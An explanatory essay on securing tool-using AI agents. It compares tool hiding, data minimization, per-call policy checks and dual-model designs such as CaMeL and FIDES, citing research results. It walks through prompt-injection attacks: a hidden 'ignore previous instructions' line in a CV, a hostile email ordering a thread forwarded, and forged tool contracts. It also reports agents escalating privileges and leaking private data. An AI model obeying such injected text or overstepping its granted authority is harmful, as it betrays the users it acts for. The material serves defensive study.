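# Should an AI agent's safety rest on what the model may do or on what it can see?

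## Where can a tool-using agent be restrained?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools to take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing files, running commands or paying a bill. A language model without tools produces only text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can leak a customer's record or send money to the wrong account before anyone reads its output.

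Designers can reduce this danger in three main ways. Visibility-based confinement withholds tools or data from the model. An action-level policy check applies a rule outside the model to allow or deny each action before it takes effect. Trained refusal means training the model to decline harmful requests and ignore hostile instructions. Each approach acts on a different part of the system that turns a model into an agent, which explains many of its strengths and weaknesses.

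### The agent loop

The harness is a layer of ordinary software between the model and the outside world. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's input from standing instructions, a definition of every available tool (its name, a plain-English description and the arguments it takes), some facts about the computer, and the user's message. All the text the model receives at a given step is its context. The model then either answers the user or requests a tool call by naming a tool and supplying its arguments. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting another call. A single user message can set off hundreds of calls, and the earlier requests and results stay in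 the context, at least until the harness condenses them to save space.

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It emits a structured request, which another program has to carry out. The model receives only the tool's definition and, later, the result, not the tool's code. This makes the harness a convenient place for controls, but the developer who wants them does not always run the harness. Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for some tools, including web search, and those calls have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives notice of them. A developer who wanted to approve every call would have to use only tools that run on the developer's own side.

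### Points of restraint

A designer can restrain a tool-using agent by having the harness leave a tool definition, a file or a message out of the model's context. When the model requests a tool call, the harness can also deny the call or ask the user to approve it before it runs. Finally, developers can restrain the model itself through training, before any task begins.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 papers on attacks and defenses and sorts the defenses in much the same way, into those that work on the text, on the model and on execution. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws five boundaries around the agent, separating it from its user, its tools, the execution of its decisions, other agents and the wider environment. These boundaries are better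 suited to tracing where a compromise begins and how it spreads, but the simpler division is enough for choosing between limiting what the agent sees, limiting what it does and training the model.

These points differ in kind, which is easy to miss because so much of an agent's configuration is text. In Codex, for example, the harness inserts a message into the context that describes the sandbox (a restricted area of the computer, with limits on file and network access) and explains when the model should ask for permission. Of the two, only the sandbox restrains the model, and Bolin notes that it covers just the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. A rule can therefore appear in the context without any software to enforce it, in which case it depends entirely on the model's training.

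### Two senses of "what it can see"

The phrase "what the model can see" covers the tools on its menu and the data in its context, and these work differently.

Removing a tool prevents an agent from taking the actions that require it. An assistant with no tool for sending mail cannot send mail, whatever it has read. This holds only if the harness also rejects calls to tools the model hasn't been offered, since the model could otherwise request a missing tool by name. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, make this an explicit assumption of their method, which reveals risky tools only when a task needs them and a trusted source has authorized their use. They contrast withholding a tool, which prevents the attempt, with guardrails, which allow or block an action after the model has attempted it.

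Removing data limits what a model knows and what can influence it. A model cannot quote a salary file it has never received, and a hostile sentence in a message it has not read cannot steer it. But the model keeps all its tools, so an assistant that has not seen the salary file can still send mail to anyone. Tools are also easier for a designer to restrict than data, because the user's request often makes clear which tools a task will need, while the risky text is frequently what the user wants the agent to read.

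The menu of tools is itself text in the context, so an attacker who can write a tool's description can try to influence the agent before it has called anything. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same hostile text, identical to the byte, either in a tool's description or in that tool's output, and measured how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 8.8% of trials when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. These are the extreme cases. For the median model, testing outputs alone understated the higher of the two rates by only 1.4 percentage points. Still, 35 of the 78 pairs of models changed order in the ranking depending on where the text appeared, which suggests that resistance to hostile text is not one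 fixed property of a model.

### Prompt injection and three older ideas

The attack in that experiment is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it was only meant to read as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This indirect form of the attack matters most for agents because they spend much of their time reading what strangers have written. A database engine can keep a command separate from the data it operates on, but a language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Labels that mark some of the text as data can make an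 attack less likely to work, but they do not guarantee that the model will treat that text as data.

A simple case helps to compare the defenses. An assistant has access to a user's mailbox, contacts and a payment tool. The user asks it to summarize an email about a budget. The email contains the figures and an instruction to forward the whole thread to an outside address.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem in a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. A confused deputy is a program like this, which holds legitimate authority and ends up using it for someone else's purposes.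 The operating system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had permission, but the compiler had no way to state whose authority it was using for which file. The email assistant is in the same position. It holds the user's authority over the mailbox, but the instruction comes from the sender, so a check of only whether the assistant may send mail will allow the forward.

Hardy thought the confused deputy problem could be solved. In his preferred solution, the user gives the program a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use, so the file's name alone is not enough to gain access. David C is less hopeful about language models, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy." He thinks designers can limit the harm the confusion causes, but doubts they can eliminate it.

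One way to restrain an agent is to apply the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They recommended it mainly because an accident or error then does less damage, and because there are fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An assistant summarizing one email needs to read that email, but it doesn't need to send anything or use the payment tool. Iyer and Babu use nearly the same example and point out that if the sending tools stay visible while the model reads an attacker's message, the defense depends entirely on whether the model refuses.

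David C describes a stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule works well for the budget email, since a stranger has no right to forward the user's mail. It works less well when the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice that arrived by email, because that task requires both the payment tool and the stranger's text.

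The remaining idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a user's every attempt to reach a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson (1972) proposed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, as a defense against a malicious user with legitimate access to a shared computer. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The study criticized a commercial operating system of the day on the last point, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to verify.

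In an agent, the natural place for such a mechanism is the point where the harness receives a tool call. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) interprets a family of recent defenses as mechanisms of this kind. Some of them use information-flow control, which labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness and checks the labels before the data is used. The paper treats injection in a tool-using agent as an authorization problem in which the content of the hostile text is secondary. Anderson's requirements also provide a quick way to test a proposed check. Codex's sandbox fails the requirement that it always be invoked if outside tools bypass it, and a second language model acting as a judge fails the requirement that the check be small enough to verify.

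Under visibility-based confinement, the harness gives the assistant a tool for reading mail but none for sending it, so the model cannot forward the budget email thread. Under an action-level policy check, the model may request the forward, but the harness denies the request under a rule, for example that mail may go only to addresses the user has named. With trained refusal, the model sees the hostile sentence and has the sending tool, but it treats the sentence as part of the email and carries on with the summary. If the sender had asked for a false total in the summary instead of a forward, neither the missing tool nor the address rule would have prevented it.

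### AgentDojo

Many of the figures that researchers use to compare such defenses come from one test suite, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with working tools and invented data. Each workplace has ordinary user tasks and attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same workplace gives 629 security cases.

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Cases | Example of an attacker goal |
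|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

In each case the suite plants the attacker's text where a stranger could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email, and then lets the agent work on the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated workplace to see, for instance, whether a message was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to judge the outcome because a good injection might hijack the judge too. They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under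 attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is fully met, so an agent that completes half of a two-part attack counts as having resisted it.

The suite has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so results from different years may not cover the same cases. The wording of the planted text also matters a great deal. In the original experiments with GPT-4o, an attack that addressed neither the model nor the user by name succeeded in 45.8% of cases, and adding the wrong name for the user cut this to 23.2%.

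Two further limits make a good score on AgentDojo less informative. First, the usual attacks are a fixed set that predates most of the defenses. Narisetty and colleagues object that a low attack success rate shows resistance to known attacks, and that researchers have too readily taken this for resistance to an attacker who adapts to the defense. A high rate is thus good evidence that a defense fails, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it works. Second, the tasks favor some defenses. Wang and colleagues observe that the user's request mostly specifies the tasks in full, so an agent can ignore any instruction it meets along the way. In real work, the agent often needs such instructions, as when a user tells it to follow the steps in a configuration file. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, is meant to correct for this. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it has longer tasks in shopping, software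 projects and daily life, and some of the third-party instructions the agent encounters are helpful.

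## What does hiding tools from the model achieve?

Developers often shorten an agent's list of tools to save money or to help the model pick the right one. Iyer and Babu treat the length of the list as a security question. In their view, a visible tool is temporary authority. While a tool for sending mail is on the list, anything that can influence the model's next choice, including a stranger's email, might cause it to send mail. Even a tool that is relevant to the user's request may not be worth this risk if the task can be finished without it.

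### How Risk-Aware Causal Gating works

Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, recalculates the menu at every step. It keeps a list of the facts that hold so far in the task, called the state, and it reads a contract for each tool. Besides a description and a cost, the contract declares:

- the tool's preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run
- its effects, which are facts that hold once it has run
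- its risk level, which is low for tools that only read, medium for reversible changes to the user's own data, and high for actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or move money
- its authorization variables, which are facts that must hold before a risky tool may appear on the menu (for sending mail, that the recipient is confirmed)

If *s* is the state and *g* the set of facts that make up the goal, a tool with preconditions *R* and effects *E* can run when *R* ⊆ *s*, and running it changes the state to *s* ∪ *E*. The task is complete when *g* ⊆ *s*. At each step the software searches for the sequence of tools that leads from *s* to *g* with the lowest score:

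score = Σ cost + λ Σ risk

In the experiments, each tool counts as one step, and the three risk levels score 0, 1 and 4. The search multiplies the risk score by λ, which sets how many extra steps it will accept to avoid risk. At the default λ of 2, one high-risk tool adds a penalty equal to eight extra steps.

The software then takes the first tool in the best sequence. If that tool carries medium or high risk and any of its authorization variables is missing from the state, the software withholds it and shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish the missing fact, such as a step that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, the software shows no risky tools and requests outside help.

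A further rule is that only a trusted step, such as a confirmation by the user or a check by the system, may establish an authorization variable, and not a tool that copies or summarizes outside content. Without this rule, text in an email could cause the recipient it names to be marked as confirmed, which would make the sending tool visible to the model.

In the budget example, the user wants a summary. The best sequence is to search the mailbox, read the email and summarize it, and the menu shows those tools in turn. Sending mail isn't part of the sequence, so the sending tool never appears.

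The protection is weaker if the user asks the assistant to reply to the budget email and send the reply, because the sending tool then has to appear at the end. In Iyer and Babu's benchmark, reading the email is the step that confirms the recipient. They specify that the confirmation comes from verified metadata, not from the body, but the same step brings the hostile text into the context, and the text is still there when the sending tool appears. They say the method does not prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorization, or harmful arguments passed to it, so it would not stop an instruction to address the reply to someone else.

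### What the tests show

Iyer and Babu built a benchmark of 100 simulated tools, with 102 ordinary tasks and 80 stress tasks in which a risky tool looks useful before it is authorized. The stress tasks include 20 email tasks that need a risky action, 20 email tasks and 20 file tasks that do not, and 20 calendar tasks with a risky shortcut. They attack each stress task with three wordings of the injected instruction, for a total of 240 trials per method. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the targeted high-risk tool.

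The first round tested the worst possible case, a scripted agent that follows every injected instruction whenever the tool it needs is on the list it is shown.

| What the menu shows | Risky tools visible per step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26.00 | 1.00 |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| The next tool on the shortest path to the goal | 0.20 | 0.25 |
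| Risk-Aware Causal Gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The agent completed all its ordinary and stress tasks under each of these menus. But with λ set to 0.5, the search kept choosing risky shortcuts that the gate then blocked, and half of the tasks that needed authorization failed.

In a second round, Iyer and Babu replaced the script with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon and compared the last two menus in the table. For every model, the rate of risky calls under attack fell from 0.25 to 0.00, and all seven still completed the tasks that required a risky action. When they let the injected text write authorization variables into the state, the rate under their method rose to 0.25.

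Nearly all of these results follow from how Iyer and Babu built the benchmark. Its software rejects any call to a tool that is not on the menu, so the 0.00 was certain before any model ran. The 0.25 comes from the 20 shortcut tasks out of 80, the only ones in which the shortest-path menu showed the targeted tool. All seven models called that tool every time they saw it. If the trials measured how easily each model is persuaded, the models would probably have differed. The researchers also forced the models to select a tool where the service allowed it, and the short menu left little opportunity to decline. The experiment confirms that the gate works as designed, but it is weak evidence of how often attacks on real agents would succeed. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the leak rates reflect their own tasks, and they call the lack of an independent benchmark the most important gap.

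The rate for forged authorization stopped at 0.25 because the forgery defeated only one of the gate's two tests. The other still required the tool to lie on the path to the goal. In a follow-up, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) attacked that second test. They forged a dangerous tool's contract so that it promised to reach the goal in one step from the starting state, and the search then chose that tool. This worked against all eight high-risk tools they tried, no value of λ prevented it, and each of six language models called the tool once it appeared. To prevent the attack, they propose comparing every contract with a signed reference copy and discarding any effect that a tool produces but did not declare. With both checks in place, an exhaustive search of the forgeries they modeled found none that worked, provided the reference copy is sound.

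Hiding tools this way removes the need to trust the model's judgment, but it requires the same trust in the contracts. Many agents get their tool descriptions from outside suppliers, and Sakib and colleagues steered some models very effectively through such descriptions.

AgentDojo provides better evidence about hiding in general because it includes a much simpler tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task will need, and the agent gets only those. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results from existing logs on 76 tasks. The filter cut attack success to 6.5%, compared with 40.2% for a defense that marks outside text as data. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks with the filter, about the same as the 67.1% it completed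 with no defense. A classifier that looks for injections reduced attack success almost as much, to 7.9%, but task completion dropped to 42.1%.

The filter chooses the tools before any hostile text arrives, so a more cleverly worded attack cannot bring back a missing tool. This makes a low attack success rate against AgentDojo's fixed attacks somewhat stronger evidence here than usual. But the filter does nothing when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. It also works poorly when the agent can only find out during the task which tools it needs. Risk-Aware Causal Gating handles this second problem by recalculating the set of available tools, but it requires a contract for every tool and a formal goal for every task.

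### Enforced and cosmetic hiding

Some software leaves tools off the list it shows the model but still runs calls to them, which defeats the purpose. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) describes this vulnerability in a program that lets agents manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The program uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its documentation described three settings as access controls that could restrict an agent to, say, read-only operations. The settings shortened the list of tools that the program advertised, but the program still ran any tool that a client requested by name. *CVE-2026-46519* calls the control "effectively cosmetic" and rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 3.6.0 fixed it.

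The interface strongly affects how likely a model is to name a tool it hasn't been shown. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. When the service constrained the model's output to the listed tools, the models invented a tool 3 times, all from two small open-weight models. When the models wrote their requests as free text for another program to parse, they invented one 34 times. In both conditions, the models rarely called real tools that had been left off the list. But the names of tools in published software are public, so an attacker can include one in an injected instruction.

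The remedy is to check permissions again when the model calls a tool. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a company system in which a gateway works out which tools a caller may use when it builds the list shown to the model, then does so again at every call and rejects any tool outside the permitted set. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a similar rule for MCP. The host keeps a list of allowed tools for each server and blocks calls to any others before the request reaches the network, even if the server has advertised them.

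The order of the checks also matters. An invented tool name has no risk level, so a rule that checks risk levels won't reject it, and a harness that runs any call its rules don't reject will run it. Iyer therefore argues that the harness should first confirm that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. A harness that rejects unknown names by default already does the most important part of these checks.

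Even enforced hiding may leave the model another way to produce a tool's effect. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, inventoried one coding agent and found that its command line could still produce 5 of 10 kinds of effect after every specialized tool was removed. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), researchers deleted the tool that a request called for, and three small models chose a different one from the list in 10 to 13 of 15 cases. A designer who hides a tool should therefore consider what the model is likely to use instead.

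### How hiding differs from denying

Once the harness enforces the menu, hiding a tool limits what the model may do. The harness blocks every call to that tool, whatever the arguments, until the menu changes. Checking each call against the same list of tools would let exactly the same calls run. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that authorization belongs at the moment of the tool call rather than in a broad grant at the start. By that standard, an enforced menu makes the right kind of decision, but makes it before the call and for the whole tool at once.

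The remaining differences are mostly in what the model sees. A model that requests a forbidden tool gets a denial, which stays in its context and may prompt it to look for a workaround. If forbidden tools are hidden, the model plans from the start with the tools it has. *Least-Privilege Auditing* suggests this as a reason the AgentDojo filter reduces task completion so little, though its data do not directly test the explanation.

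Hiding tools also leaves less text for the model to read. In Iyer and Babu's simulation, listing all 100 tools used about 29,900 tokens (the units in which models process text) per task, while their method used 1,350. If a hidden tool has a hostile description, that description never reaches the model.

However, hiding a tool loses information that a permission check would provide. If an assistant asked to summarize an email requests permission to forward it, the denied request is a strong sign that the email is hostile, and an administrator can investigate. If the sending tool is hidden, the model will probably make no request, so nobody learns of the attack.

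Tools are also hidden before the model has written any arguments, so the decision to hide a tool cannot depend on them. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must raise a standing rent payment but also receives an injected instruction to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a defense based on tool names has to permit both or neither.

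### Showing a tool's privilege instead of hiding it

A designer might instead leave powerful tools available and tell the model how powerful they are. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 544 scenarios with eight models. The danger in these scenarios, which include no attacker, is that the agent uses more authority than it needs.

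Each scenario has six tools that can all do the job. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Three standard tools do this through the normal personnel system, and three risky ones bypass it, for instance by writing directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error and a second call succeeds, while the risky tools always work. The agent has five turns.

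The researchers compared five conditions. The first used a plain prompt. The second added an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. The third instead added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10," and the fourth combined the labels with the instruction. The fifth was a control, with labels that gave each tool's typical response time. The model could ignore the instruction and the labels.

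In the table, early escalation is the share of scenarios in which the agent used a risky tool before trying all three standard ones. Safe completion is the share of scenarios it finished without using any risky tool. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Early escalation: plain prompt | With labels | With labels and instruction | Safe completion: plain prompt | With labels | With labels and instruction |
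|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Privilege labels reduced early escalation in every model that often escalated early. Response-time labels did not, and they raised DeepSeek's rate to 30.7%, so the reduction comes from the information about privilege, not the extra text. But privilege labels alone barely changed the rate of safe completion for most models. The agents mostly delayed the risky step. When asked to publish an article, Qwen3.5-397B with a plain prompt tried one standard tool, got an error and used a risky tool. With labels, it tried all three standard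 tools before using the same risky one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, scored low because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though it is arguably the safer response. For Claude and GPT-5.2, the instruction without labels produced the highest rates of safe completion, at 30.0% and 68.9%. Llama-3.1-8B requested tools that were not on its menu in 96 scenarios with the plain prompt and in 296 with labels, which is another reason for a harness to reject unlisted names.

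Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort complement to enforcement, not a substitute for it. Even under the best condition, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a risky tool, whereas enforcement that hid those tools would have reduced their use to zero. The model would still have to choose among the remaining tools, and labels can help with that choice.

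Both methods depend on someone rating the tools correctly. Iyer and Babu had two people rate each tool and took the higher rating when they disagreed. Parkinson and colleagues had a language model draft the labels for 3,264 tools. An independent rater checked 150 of them and agreed on the class of privilege for 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater put the tool in the highest class and the label did not. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two small models still showed most of the improvement. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it also suggests that a model may follow a wrong label.

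## What does hiding data from the model achieve?

An assistant that has to read an email and then answer it needs both the reading tool and the sending tool, so limiting its tools does little to protect it. Its designer can instead withhold some of the data, either secrets the model might leak or hostile text it might obey.

Hiding secrets and hiding hostile text call for different arrangements. The harness can often leave a secret out because the task doesn't need it, but hostile text usually arrives inside material that the task requires, so some part of the system has to read it.

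### Noninterference

The strictest standard for hiding is noninterference, which means that changing the hidden data changes nothing that an observer without access to it can see. If someone swapped one salary file for another, the people who receive the agent's mail would notice no difference. The same idea works in reverse for hostile text, so that results that should depend only on trusted data stay the same whatever a stranger writes in an email.

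Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a related property called observation confinement. If two states of the world look the same to an agent, it behaves the same way in both:

project(*s*₁, *r*) = project(*s*₂, *r*) ⇒ α(project(*s*₁, *r*), ω) = α(project(*s*₂, *r*), ω)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two states of the whole system, and project(*s*, *r*) is the slice of state *s* that an agent with role *r* receives. The agent is α, and ω stands for everything else that could vary, including the random choices in the model's output. In one of Sterling's examples, several agents help report software flaws to the companies responsible. The agent that tracks a patch receives data about only one flaw, so its behavior cannot depend on the details of another company's flaw.

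The proof is very short because Sterling defines an agent as a function of its slice. Building a harness that fits the definition is harder. A tool that reads a record outside the slice violates the definition, and another agent can copy hidden data into a record that both agents share. Observation confinement is narrower than noninterference, since it covers only the agent's own behavior. If the harness attaches a hidden file to an outgoing message, the agent behaves the same whatever the file contains, but the recipient can read it.

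A model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so a definition for real agents has to compare probabilities. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Suppose two inputs differ only in data that the observer is not allowed to see. If every run finishes, the observer must see each possible result with the same probability in both cases. The definition lets hidden data affect whether a run finishes. If the two inputs fail to finish with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the statistical distance between what the observer sees in the two cases is at most (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2. Garby and colleagues proved that every program in their language satisfies this definition, and a computer checked the proof.

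### Data minimization

Before a harness can withhold secrets, someone has to decide which data a task needs. Data minimization means giving the agent only that data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) described an early version for language models. It considers an assistant that holds a user's personal details and talks to outsiders on the user's behalf, for instance to book a restaurant. The restaurant may need a phone number, but it doesn't need the user's medical history.

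In the simplest design, one model receives all the user's details along with an instruction to share only what is appropriate. The outsider's questions go into the same context, so the outsider can change what the model treats as appropriate. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking. In their example, the outsider invents an alien invasion and asks for the user's data to save Earth.

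AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first reads the user's task and privacy preferences and selects the details that are suitable to share. The second then talks to the outsider with only those details in its context. If the outsider asks for more, the agent has to go back to the user. As with AgentDojo's tool filter, the selection happens before any hostile text arrives.

With Gemini Ultra as the model, the simple agent protected 94% of the data it should have withheld when the outsider asked ordinary questions. One hijacking question reduced this to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack and lost little usefulness. AirGapAgent still leaks when the first model wrongly selects a detail, because that detail is then available to anyone who asks. The test was fairly simple, with invented user profiles, clearly separated fields and only one question per conversation.

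*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) looks for the least data a user can disclose and still get a useful answer, and finds that more capable models need less. This helps because people often use the most capable models for sensitive tasks, and those models run on someone else's computers. *Minim* (2026) trims an agent's structured observations locally before sending them to a remote model.

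Minimization fails if the agent can fetch what the user left out. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to return a purchase and gives an agent the item's name, the purchase date and the reason. The shop's form requires one more field. A person might leave it blank, but the agent can search for the answer in the order history in the user's logged-in account. While searching, it collects other private details in its context. The form's help text then suggests that extra information would be useful, and the agent may supply some. The page contains no hidden text and no instruction to abandon the user's task.

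Cheong and colleagues tested three web agents with six models on job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The average rate of unauthorized disclosure was about 37%. That figure depends on a strict definition that counts any optional field the agent fills in. When the researchers supplied the missing field, disclosure fell by more than half. Agents told to use only authorized sources completed just 30% of tasks, and disclosure still occurred in 77% of those.

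These agents had been given less data, but nothing prevented them from getting more. Removing access to the order history would have prevented that, but it would have left the form incomplete. Cheong and colleagues instead proposed a check that inspects each field just before submission and deletes unauthorized content. It removed over 96% of the unauthorized disclosures without reducing task completion any further. This is a check on an action, and it worked even though the model had already seen the data.

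### The dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL

Minimization helps less against hostile text in a document that the agent has to read. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed addressing this with the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model reads the document and another decides what to do. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the pattern and a flaw in it.

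A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, the harness stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1. The privileged model can have the harness display $email-summary-1 to the user without reading it. In the budget example, only the quarantined model reads the instruction to forward the thread, and it has no tools to forward it with.

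The flaw appears when the quarantined model's answer becomes part of an action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps and leaves the quarantined model to find the address. Hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the harness then sends the document there, even though the plan itself is unchanged.

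Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw and designed CaMeL to correct it. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If the program extracts Bob's address from an email, the interpreter marks the address as derived from that email. If a rule for the sending tool allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and asks the user about an unfamiliar address. Willison likes that these protections do not rely on more AI, but worries that somebody has to write the rules and that users who see too many requests will approve them without thinking.

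The design also helps keep the user's data private. The privileged model needs to be capable, so it will often run in the cloud, but it sees only the user's request. The quarantined model has an easier task, so it could be a smaller model running on the user's own computer. The cloud provider would then never receive the contents of the mailbox.

Garby and colleagues used AgentDojo's 144 banking cases to measure how much of the protection comes from separating the two models and how much from the rules. In 97 cases, the attack needs a tool call that a program written for the user's task would never contain, so the separation should be enough. In the other 47, the program might already contain the call the attacker wants.

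They then ran CaMeL with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Without the rules, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and when there was no attack, CaMeL finished 66.7% of the user tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the rules, none of 588 attack runs succeeded, but both models finished only 37.5% of the tasks. Against these attacks, the rules prevented very little and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. But an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on cases like Bob's address, where the separation gives no protection.

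Two of the five successful attacks got past the separation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. This gave the hostile text control over the tools even though the privileged model never read it. Even with the rules switched on, CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in its tracking.

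### How FIDES works

Microsoft's FIDES combines hidden data with a systematic use of labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe its design and tests. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it. Data derived from two sources is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it:

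(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of the two.

The same rule applies to the model's context. It is hard to tell which passages influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of everything the model read. This is safe, but once a stranger's email enters the context, every later tool call counts as untrusted, and the harness has to block any that could do harm. An agent with labels and no way of hiding data could read the budget email but then do very little else.

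FIDES therefore hides any data whose label would make the context's label more restrictive. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the budget email and wants the assistant to send it to a manager:

1. The planner, which is the model that chooses tool calls, requests the email. The harness stores the untrusted subject and body in variables and shows the planner their names. Any trusted fields remain visible.
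2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarize the body. The harness puts the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner requests a message to the manager and gives the summary's variable as the text.
4. The harness replaces the variable with its contents, checks the labels against a policy and sends the message.

The planner has read nothing untrusted, so its decision to send the message is trusted even though the message's text is not. The hostile sentence can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave out a figure or return nothing. FIDES does not prevent this, but the summary keeps its untrusted label, which the application can show to the user.

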